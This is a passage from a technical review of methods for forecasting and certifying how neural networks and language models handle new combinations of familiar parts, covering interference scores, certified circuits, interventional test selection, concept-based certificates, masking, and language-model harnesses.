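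For Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta, the researchers report a correlation of −0.855 between interference and accuracy. They calculated it by sorting the questions by interference score, dividing them into bins and using each bin's average accuracy. (The appendix gives 0.885 for this comparison, with a positive sign because it runs from high interference to low.) For individual questions, the correlation was −0.210, so the score accounts for only about 4% of the variation in whether an answer is right, and averaging within bins hides the rest of that variation.

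The score helps a tester decide which questions to try first. The model got 78.4% of the combined questions wrong, so testing them in random order would find failures at about that rate. If the tester instead works down from the highest score, the failure rate averages about 87% over the possible stopping points. Two larger models, OLMo-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, showed similar gains.

The researchers also tested factual questions in ten languages. They took the direction for each fact from the English question and a set of directions for each language from ordinary text in that language, so the forecast needs no translation. For Llama-3.2-3B, the forecast beat chance in every language, with correlations for individual questions from −0.08 in Chinese to −0.29 in Dutch. For two other models, it beat the baseline in 19 of 20 cases, although the gain for Japanese on Llama 2 was small enough to be due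 to chance. The exception was Chinese on Qwen2.5-14B. Lu and colleagues suggest that Qwen, which was trained on a lot of Chinese text, may retrieve some facts directly in Chinese. If so, the score would measure the difficulty of a combination that the model never performs.

### What the interference score misses

A model can keep its concepts perfectly separate and still combine them by the wrong rule. In the table of ten shapes and ten colours, a model that adds might have directions for shape 3 and colour 4 that are at right angles. Its interference score would be zero, but it would answer 6 even if the designer wanted 12. Similarly, on SCAN, some networks responded to "jump twice" with three jumps. Lu and colleagues attribute many errors on such short commands to confusion between operators, which the score is not designed to detect.

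The score also has no threshold below which a combination is safe. It ranks combinations within one model, and its raw values are not comparable between models. Even the ranking was imperfect for OLMo and Qwen, because the questions with the highest scores were not consistently the hardest.

Setting up the score also requires some knowledge of combined inputs. Lu and colleagues choose which layer to measure by checking forecasts against a development set with known results. They also subtract the average activation of each broad group of inputs, such as questions on one topic. Without this subtraction, the correlation on two-step questions changed sign, from −0.210 to +0.178, and the ranking did slightly worse than chance. A tester without combined inputs with known answers would struggle to notice this mistake.

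The combinations in the language-model tests may not have been new, because the models' original training data may have included some of the two-step facts, or the facts in other languages. Only the SCAN experiments controlled for this.

### What Certified Circuits certifies

In *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026), "certified" refers to the stability of a circuit. Methods for finding circuits start from a set of examples, such as 50 photographs of crocodiles, and swapping a few photographs can change the result. Anani and colleagues therefore delete each photograph with a probability of 60%, run an ordinary circuit-finding method on the rest, and repeat this 1,000 times. They keep a component only if they can conclude with high confidence that the method selects it in more than 95% of such runs.

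To see why this gives a guarantee, suppose someone replaces one photograph. In 60% of the runs, the random deletion removes that photograph anyway, so the replacement can affect at most 40% of them. The method still selects the component in more than 95 − 40 = 55% of the runs, which is a majority. In general, if p is the deletion probability and τ is the required share of runs, the majority is safe against r changes as long as

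τ − (1 − pʳ) ≥ ½.

With p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, this holds for one change but not for two. In tests on the language model GPT-2, the guarantee covered up to 59 changes, but each run then deleted 99% of the prompts.

The theorem states that a certified component would keep its certified status after the change. The proof establishes something slightly weaker, that a majority of runs would still select the component. If the whole procedure were repeated, the share of runs selecting it could be between 55% and 95%, and the component could lose its certification.

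The circuits also did well on unfamiliar photographs. The table gives accuracy for ResNet-101, an image classifier, on ordinary ImageNet photographs and on three out-of-distribution (OOD) sets.

| Photographs | Full model | Ordinary circuit | Certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (in-distribution) | 78% | 83% | 95% |
| ImageNet-C (blurred) | 57% | 72% | 92% |
| OOD-CV (unusual settings and poses) | 20% | 73% | 93% |
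| ImageNet-A (selected to fool classifiers) | 7% | 60% | 94% |

A part of the network can score higher than the whole network because of how the researchers measure accuracy. To score the crocodile circuit, they switch off the channels outside it and show it only photographs of crocodiles, so a circuit that labelled every photograph "crocodile" would score 100%. The tester also has to know what is in a photograph before choosing which circuit to use. For each set of photographs, the table gives the best result among the circuit sizes the researchers tried.

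Users can learn little from these results about the full model, which is what people normally run. On ImageNet-A, the certified circuits were right 94% of the time and the full model 7%, so anyone using the circuits to predict the model's answers would have been wrong on at least 87% of the photographs. Anani and colleagues warn against treating certified circuits as complete accounts of a model's behaviour.

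Testers can still use the circuits to get ideas for tests. For digital watches, the certified components responded to watch faces and dials, while the components that certification dropped responded mostly to hands, wrists and other things that often appear with watches. A tester might therefore try photographs of watches that nobody is wearing.

### From a mechanism to a guarantee

Suppose researchers find a circuit in a model and conclude that it multiplies the shape number by the colour number. To infer that the model will get the 81 untrained pairs right, they need to know that they have interpreted the circuit correctly, that the model uses the same circuit for those pairs, and that nothing else in the network changes the answer.

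The first of these is hard to establish even in a tiny network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to enumerate the possible explanations, and they found many circuits that reproduce its behaviour perfectly, and several valid interpretations of a single circuit. They also searched the network for two different XOR algorithms, and both fitted perfectly, each in more than one place. The usual tests, including interventions on activations, did not single out one explanation.

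For XOR this makes no practical difference, because anyone can check all four inputs. It matters when two explanations fit a model equally well on familiar inputs but lead to different predictions for new ones. Internal evidence, like behavioural evidence, then doesn't settle which prediction is right, and a tester has to run the model on an input where the predictions differ.

Researchers also need a way to tell whether what they learned from one model applies to another. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes a test of whether two models work in the same way, without describing how either works. The test alters parts of each model that are irrelevant to the task, then measures whether the altered copy's representations are closer to those of its original than to those of the other model. A score near 1 means that the comparison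 does not distinguish the two models.

Sun and Toneva built 600 transformers that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. The transformers used six algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting, and all were at least 96% accurate. On a test of similarity between models, pairs that shared an algorithm scored high. The average score was 0.43 for pairs that used different sorting algorithms and 0.01 for pairs that combined a sorting model with a counting model, so the test detected differences that accuracy did not show.

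They also compared GPT-2 with Pythia, another family of language models, on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to". Earlier studies had found that the two families use different circuits to predict "Mary" as the next word. The average score was 0.13 between the families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them. A forecast that works for one family may therefore fail for the other, even on a task that both can do. A high score would be some reason to apply one model's forecast to another, but the test uses familiar kinds of sentences and cannot show that the models will handle new combinations alike.

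Even a correct interpretation of a circuit may not hold for new inputs. The bracket networks that switched to the first-bracket rule, and the heads that changed what they attended to, are direct evidence that a network can process new combinations differently. If a network stores one regularity in several pieces, as the trained skull network seemed to, a circuit found in one context may cover only one of them. Components outside the circuit can also affect the answer, as they did for ResNet-101 on ImageNet-A. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of using interpretability for safety.

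Forecasts from attention patterns avoid some of these problems because they need only a reliable link between a pattern and a behaviour, not knowledge of the true mechanism. But researchers establish that link by testing earlier networks on new combinations, so the evidence for it comes only from those networks. In the bracket experiments, the link weakened for networks with unfamiliar training settings, where the AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.73 even though the task, data and basic design stayed the same. A large language model differs from these networks in all three respects, so researchers would have to test it on some new combinations to find out whether the link still holds.

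## Interventions and built-in structure as sources of guarantees

Testers who have to run a model on some new combinations can choose the ones that are most informative about the rest. In *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) propose Interventional Separation Selection (ISS), a method for choosing such tests and deciding when to stop. Other researchers build systems that divide a task into familiar pieces, so that fewer combinations are new.

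### Tests that separate the candidates

ISS has four steps:

1. List every candidate model that fits the data.
2. Choose an intervention for which at least two candidates predict different answers. By default this is the cheapest one, where cost measures how far the intervention departs from an observed input.
3. Carry it out on the real system, and discard every candidate that predicted a different answer.
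4. Repeat until no intervention within a cost limit R separates any two remaining candidates.

In the table of ten shapes and ten colours, suppose that changing either the shape or the colour takes one unit of effort. Three candidates fit the 19 training pairs. One multiplies, one adds, and a mixed candidate multiplies for shapes 1 to 5 and adds for shapes 6 to 10. The tester starts from shape 3 with colour 1, where all three give 3, and then changes the colour to 4. The multiplying and mixed candidates now give 12, and the adding candidate gives 6. The real model outputs 12, so the tester discards the adding candidate.

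The other two candidates give the same answer for every pair that differs from the starting pair in only one part, so for R = 1 the tester can stop after one test. For R = 2, the tester may change both parts. Shape 6 with colour 4 gives 24 by multiplication and 9 by the mixed rule, so a second test, on this pair, leaves one candidate, which determines the whole table.

Khanzadeh and colleagues prove that if the true model is on the initial list, every surviving candidate agrees with it on every intervention within the cost limit. The true model is never discarded because it always predicts the right answer, and at the end all the survivors agree with one another. This guarantee has no error probability, and the tester can tell when to stop by looking only at the survivors. If no candidate survives, the true model was not on the list.

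They also prove a lower bound for learners that only observe. Let D(A, B) be the share of interventions within the cost limit on which models A and B disagree. If A and B both fit the data, a learner that only observes has no way to tell which is true. Whatever model M it settles on,

D(M, A) + D(M, B) ≥ D(A, B),

so in one of the two cases M is wrong on at least half of D(A, B) of the interventions. The multiplying and adding models disagree on 81 of the 99 pairs other than the starting one. A learner that sees only the training pairs therefore has a worst-case error of at least 41%, however many examples it gets.

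ISS needs few tests because it starts from a list of candidates. The lower bounds for black-box testing do not assume such a list. However, even deciding whether any intervention within a cost limit separates two candidates is NP-complete, so no known algorithm does this quickly in every case.

### Digits in red and green ink

Khanzadeh and colleagues tried this on images of three handwritten digits. One digit is a pointer, and the other two are on the left and right. Digits from 5 to 9 count as large. If the pointer is small, it selects the left digit, and if it is large, it selects the right. The label is "yes" if the selected digit is large and "no" otherwise. In the training images, large digits were nearly red and small digits nearly green, so a rule based on colour gives the same labels as a rule based on shape. A small red digit is a new combination of familiar parts.

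Ordinary image networks trained on 60,000 such images made no errors on held-out images. The researchers then edited one digit at a time, changing its ink or swapping it for a digit of the other size. The networks' answers differed from the shape-based labels on 26% of these edits. The ink rule and the shape rule give different labels on 26.6% of them, so the networks had almost certainly learned the ink rule. The networks' rate fell to 3% when one training digit in ten had ink of a random hue, and to 13% when one in a hundred did.

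Some of the edits used shades between green and red, which are new parts. In a simpler version with only pure red and pure green, every edit combined a familiar size with a familiar colour, and the networks disagreed with the shape-based labels half the time.

To test ISS itself, the researchers built a different kind of network, in which a separate small network reduces each digit to a single number and a final step passes on the number for the selected digit. The auditor knows this layout but not how each number depends on shape and ink. Infinitely many candidates fit the auditor's log of 3,000 images, so a program calculates whether any two of them differ by more than 0.05 in output probability.

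Hue runs from 0 (green) to 1 (red). With a limit of 0.5 on the total change in hue, ISS certified each network using an average of 13.6 of the roughly 212 permitted edits per image. The researchers then ran all the permitted edits as a check. The certificate was correct in all 1,728 runs where the true model was among the candidates.

The figure of 13.6 is weak evidence about novel compositions, however. Small digits in the training images have a hue of at most 0.25 and large ones at least 0.75, and the edits use steps of 0.1. Within a limit of 0.5, no edit can make a small digit as red as the large ones, so ISS was mostly certifying behaviour on in-between shades. A limit of 1 includes the new combinations, and ISS then needed an average of 37.6 of the 757 edits. In the version with two colours, ISS needed at most six of the 21 edits that change one or two properties. Each certificate covers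 edits to only one image.

### Certificates when no candidate is right

Suppose the model of shapes and colours always multiplies, except that it gives 15 for shape 7 with colour 9. It would pass both tests in the example above, and the tester would wrongly certify it. The method would not reveal the mistake, because the tester tries only interventions on which the candidates disagree.

Khanzadeh and colleagues built three networks to show this. Each produces a number for the pointer, as in the candidates, but uses a second reading of the pointer to select the left or right digit. The two readings agree on all observed images, so the candidates fit the log perfectly. When the auditor could intervene only by editing the image, the certificates were correct, because some candidate still described how the network behaves. When the auditor could also change the pointer's number inside the network,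 97% of the certificates at a limit of 1 were invalid. According to every candidate, changing this number could change which digit the network selects, but it had no effect.

Twenty random checks refuted 69% of these void certificates. Random checks can find such errors because they do not depend on where the candidates disagree, but passing them certifies nothing. If every void certificate were wrong on the same share of interventions, a detection rate of 69% would imply a share of about 6%, and catching 95% of the void certificates would take about 50 checks. The same arithmetic applies to any random test, so ISS saves tests only to the extent that its list of candidates can be trusted.

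The networks with two colours had the same fault. Their answers followed the ink, but a probe would have missed this because the pointer's internal value gave the correct size for 99% of digits whose ink did not match their size, which suggests that the networks used shape.

This guarantee therefore depends on the true model being on the list. The designers of the digit networks could confirm that by reading the layout. For a large language model, the candidates would have to refer to variables spread over many activations, and researchers would first have to find those variables. Méloux and colleagues found several equally good explanations of a network with only two hidden layers of three units.

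### Mechanisms that respond alike

*SIFT* (Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general limit on interventions for language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Such reasoning is faithful if the model uses it to reach the answer. Testers often edit one step and see whether the answer changes. Under the theorem, a detector that relies only on responses to interventions cannot distinguish a faithful mechanism from one in which the text plays no part if both respond identically. For example, if a tester inserts an error and the answer stays the same, the model may have ignored the text, or it may have noticed the error and corrected it.

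This is close to true by definition, since a detector that receives the same responses must return the same verdict. How much the limit matters depends on which interventions the tester can make. The multiplying and adding models respond alike to every change of colour when the shape is 1, but not when it is 3. For functionally equivalent models, the limit does not weaken a certificate about outputs. ISS stays within this limit because it certifies only how a system responds and does not identify the mechanism.

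A detector that also uses activations falls outside the theorem, but it may not be much better. Mohammad and colleagues built one and compared its verdicts on pairs of texts that differ only in ways that should not matter, such as wording or language. Its verdicts differed 64% less often than those of the best ordinary detector. But combining four runs of an ordinary detector with different random seeds raised its score to 0.71, against 0.72 for theirs. Their detector also declined to judge 51% of the texts. More than 80% of the instability in the detectors' verdicts came from random variation between runs, although the researchers had predicted a much larger effect from the changes in the texts.

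### Reading each part separately

A designer can also try to build a model so that the assumptions hold. Concept-based models, for instance, name the parts in a picture, such as "beak type 2" and "tail type 7", then look up in a table which class has those parts. In *What You See Is What You Certify*, Ngo, Nguyen Duc and colleagues (2026) say that such a model certifies a class if the parts it names match that class and no other. Each certificate covers a single picture and comes with no guaranteed error rate, so it is weaker than the guarantees discussed so far.

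Ngo and colleagues used artificial pictures of birds from 50 classes. Each class has a unique combination of five parts, and each part comes in 3 to 9 variants. They held out ten classes at a time but kept every variant in training, so the held-out classes were new combinations of familiar parts. The lookup table included the held-out classes and was correct by construction.

Two standard concept-based models named the wrong class in 93% and 94% of the certificates they issued for held-out birds. The lookup was correct, but the models had misidentified the parts. Because they processed the whole image at once, they could predict one part from another that usually appeared with it in training. One of them recognised at least 94% of each kind of part on familiar birds, but only 26% of the tails on new ones. The misidentified parts often formed a familiar combination, so the lookup returned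 a familiar class. After retraining, 99.8% of that model's wrong certificates named a class from training.

In the researchers' own design, OCVE, one network finds each part and cuts it out of the picture. A reader then identifies the part from the cut-out alone, or can report that the part is not visible. The system abstains unless the remaining parts match exactly one class.

| What the model uses to identify a part | Wrong certificates | Held-out pictures certified |
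|---|---|---|
| whole picture, all parts together | 93.3% | 46% |
| whole picture, a separate network for each part | 33.0% | 32% |
| features of a shared network, taken from the part's area | 13.8% | 37% |
| its own cut-out (OCVE) | 0.4% | 52% |

When the models had to choose only among held-out classes, the designs in the last three rows had nearly the same accuracy, 78% to 81%, so accuracy would have been a poor guide to which design's certificates to trust. Some of the difference between the designs also came from the training labels, which had taught the models in the first two rows to name parts even when a picture did not show them. After the researchers corrected this and made the models ignore parts that could not be found, the error rate fell to 60.1% in the first row and 5.6% in the second.

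If the lookup table is correct and contains the true class, a certificate can be wrong only if the model misreads at least d parts, where d is the number of parts that rule out the closest rival class. Suppose a model reads five parts and misreads each one independently 1% of the time. With d = 2, the chance of a wrong certificate is at most 10 × 0.01², or 0.1%, because there are 10 ways to pick two parts from five. In one analysis of the bird pictures, all 22 wrong certificates had d = 1, and none of the 1,195 certificates with a higher d was wrong.

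This safeguard failed on photographs of real traffic signs, where the separate readers still produced wrong certificates 67% of the time on new kinds of sign, compared with 99.8% for the standard approach. All 29 certificates with d = 2 were wrong. In 16 of them, one reader had misread both the symbol and the text, so the two errors were not independent.

Anyone can confirm from OCVE's code that each reader receives only its own cut-out. Checking the lookup table requires knowledge of the subject. For the traffic signs, the researchers derived a table from the signs' names, then compared it with photographs and corrected 728 of its 2,000 entries. Testers can estimate the readers' reliability statistically, part by part, provided that the parts in new pictures look like those in the tests.

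### Hiding information during training

OCVE hides the rest of the picture from each reader. Marincat (2026), in *What You Can't See Is Still What You Learn*, tested whether hiding information also helps a system learn to combine operations. Marincat preregistered the study, fixing the hypotheses and pass marks before training 60 small systems. Each system calls the same small language model four times in a row, and each call passes a message of learned numbers to the next.

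The task is to apply up to three arithmetic operations to a starting number, with results wrapping around at 17. One test starts from 2, applies 5x + 6 twice to get 16 and then 1, and then applies 3x + 12 to get 15. The systems' training covered all twelve operations and many chains of them. No test chain computed the same function as any training chain, which meets Pruthi and colleagues' strict standard for new combinations.

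In the masked systems, each call could see only its own instruction, the shared question and the incoming message. In other systems, it could also see the other calls' instructions. Some systems had labels marking each instruction as "mine" or "other". In another condition, irrelevant text of the same length replaced the other calls' instructions. The table gives median accuracy over twelve systems per condition; guessing would score 5.9%.

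| Condition | New chains of two | New chains of three |
|---|---|---|
| masked, no labels | 100% | 100% |
| masked, labels | 100% | 100% |
| all instructions visible, no labels | 11.6% | 8.3% |
| all instructions visible, labels | 15.4% | 14.1% |
| irrelevant text in place of other instructions, labels | 94.2% | 95.1% |

Every masked system beat its matched partner by more than the required margin. With labels, the median advantage was 85 percentage points for chains of two and 86 for chains of three. An earlier study by Marincat found a similar advantage but missed one of its own pass marks, with a median accuracy of 69.88% against a required 70%.

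The experiment leaves open why masking helps. Masking removes distracting instructions, but it also identifies the instruction each call should follow. Labels were meant to separate these explanations by giving the unmasked systems the same information. None of the twelve unmasked systems with labels learned to follow them, so the comparison could not show whether that information would have been enough. With irrelevant text, seven of the twelve systems generalised fully, four failed to learn the task and one succeeded in part, a result that was inconclusive under the preregistered criteria.

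Marincat also reports that each system's results were visible as soon as it finished, although the plan was to wait for all 60, and that some records of the checks no longer exist. All 60 systems learned the same twelve operations, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other tasks.

Masking could greatly reduce the testing needed to guarantee correct answers, though it does not guarantee them by itself. There are 29,376 ways to combine three of the twelve operations, in order and with repeats, with one of 17 starting values. If each call handles every operation and incoming value correctly, every chain is correct, so a tester needs to check only 204 cases at each of the three positions. A tester can confirm the masking by reading the code. It is harder to confirm that a message for a given value, such as 5, works equally well whichever operations produced it, because a message consists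 of many numbers and could also contain information about those operations. Marincat tested this by swapping messages between runs. In all 18 masked systems tested, a message from another run with the same value left the answer unchanged, and a message with a different value changed it as predicted. These swaps covered only a finite set of cases that the systems had already answered correctly.

### Harnesses that make each call familiar

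Hiding information from a model can help it generalize out of domain. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares a model that reads everything written so far with one that solves each subtask in isolation. In-distribution, the paper's guarantees for the two differ only by a constant factor. Out of domain, the model that reads everything can fail because it learned to rely on text outside the current subtask. Although it can represent the correct rule, a preference for simple solutions can lead it to this shortcut, which isolation makes impossible.

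Developers can isolate subtasks without changing the model by using a harness, the software around a language model that decides what text goes into each call. *Language model harnesses are compositional generalizers* (Zhang and Khattab, 2026) argues that a good harness makes every call in-distribution even when the whole task is new. For instance, to count certain entries in a very long list, the main model can write a short program that splits the list, sends each piece to a fresh call and adds up the results, so that no call has to handle the whole list.

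In the follow-up paper, *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) trained models on short versions of six tasks and tested them on versions 2 to 64 times as long. With a harness of this kind, results on the long versions closely followed results in training, while the same model without a harness improved much less on the long versions. A strategy learned by sorting questions into types also carried over to finding spam.

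The guarantee would come from the claim that each call is in-distribution, but Zhang and colleagues use that term loosely. In a footnote, they define it as covering any prompt to which a model can reasonably respond, whether or not the model trained on anything like it. This makes the claim hard to refute, because a call that fails can count as out-of-distribution. Their more informative finding is that, on a task with known intermediate answers, the individual calls were about as accurate in the long version as in the short one.

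Even accurate calls give a wrong result if the program combines them wrongly. Hurley (2026), in *Testing whether language model harnesses transfer the wrong strategy*, gives the example of two batches of emails, one written by Alice and Bob and the other by Alice, Carol and Bob. Counting the senders in each batch correctly gives 2 and 3, but there are only 3 senders in total, not 5. Adding the counts from each batch would work for emails, but for senders it counts Alice and Bob twice. The adding model in the table of shapes and colours similarly combines familiar parts by the wrong rule.

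Hurley tested whether training with a harness makes a model more likely to add when it should not, but the results were inconclusive. On 13 matched pairs of tasks, the trained model double-counted as often as the original, twice with one random seed and once with another. The estimated effect on accuracy went from −0.08 to −0.46 when only the seed changed. The predicted failure also depends on the harness leading the model to treat the two tasks as the same, which Hurley did not measure.

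In these harnesses the model writes the combining program itself, so a person would have to check it on every new task. For a task that comes up often, a developer can write that program by hand and check it once. Tests then only need to bound the error rate of the calls. Suppose an answer depends on 100 calls that must all be right, and the developer wants the answer to be right at least 95% of the time. A failure rate of at most 0.05% per call is enough, because the chance that any of the 100 fails is then at most 100 × 0.05% = 5%, whether or not the failures are independent. By the formula for random tests, about 6,000 tests without a failure would establish that rate with 95% confidence. This requires the pieces in use to come from the same distribution as the pieces in the tests, which is stricter than requiring them to look familiar. Under that condition, the number of tests does not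 depend on how many different lists the pieces could form.
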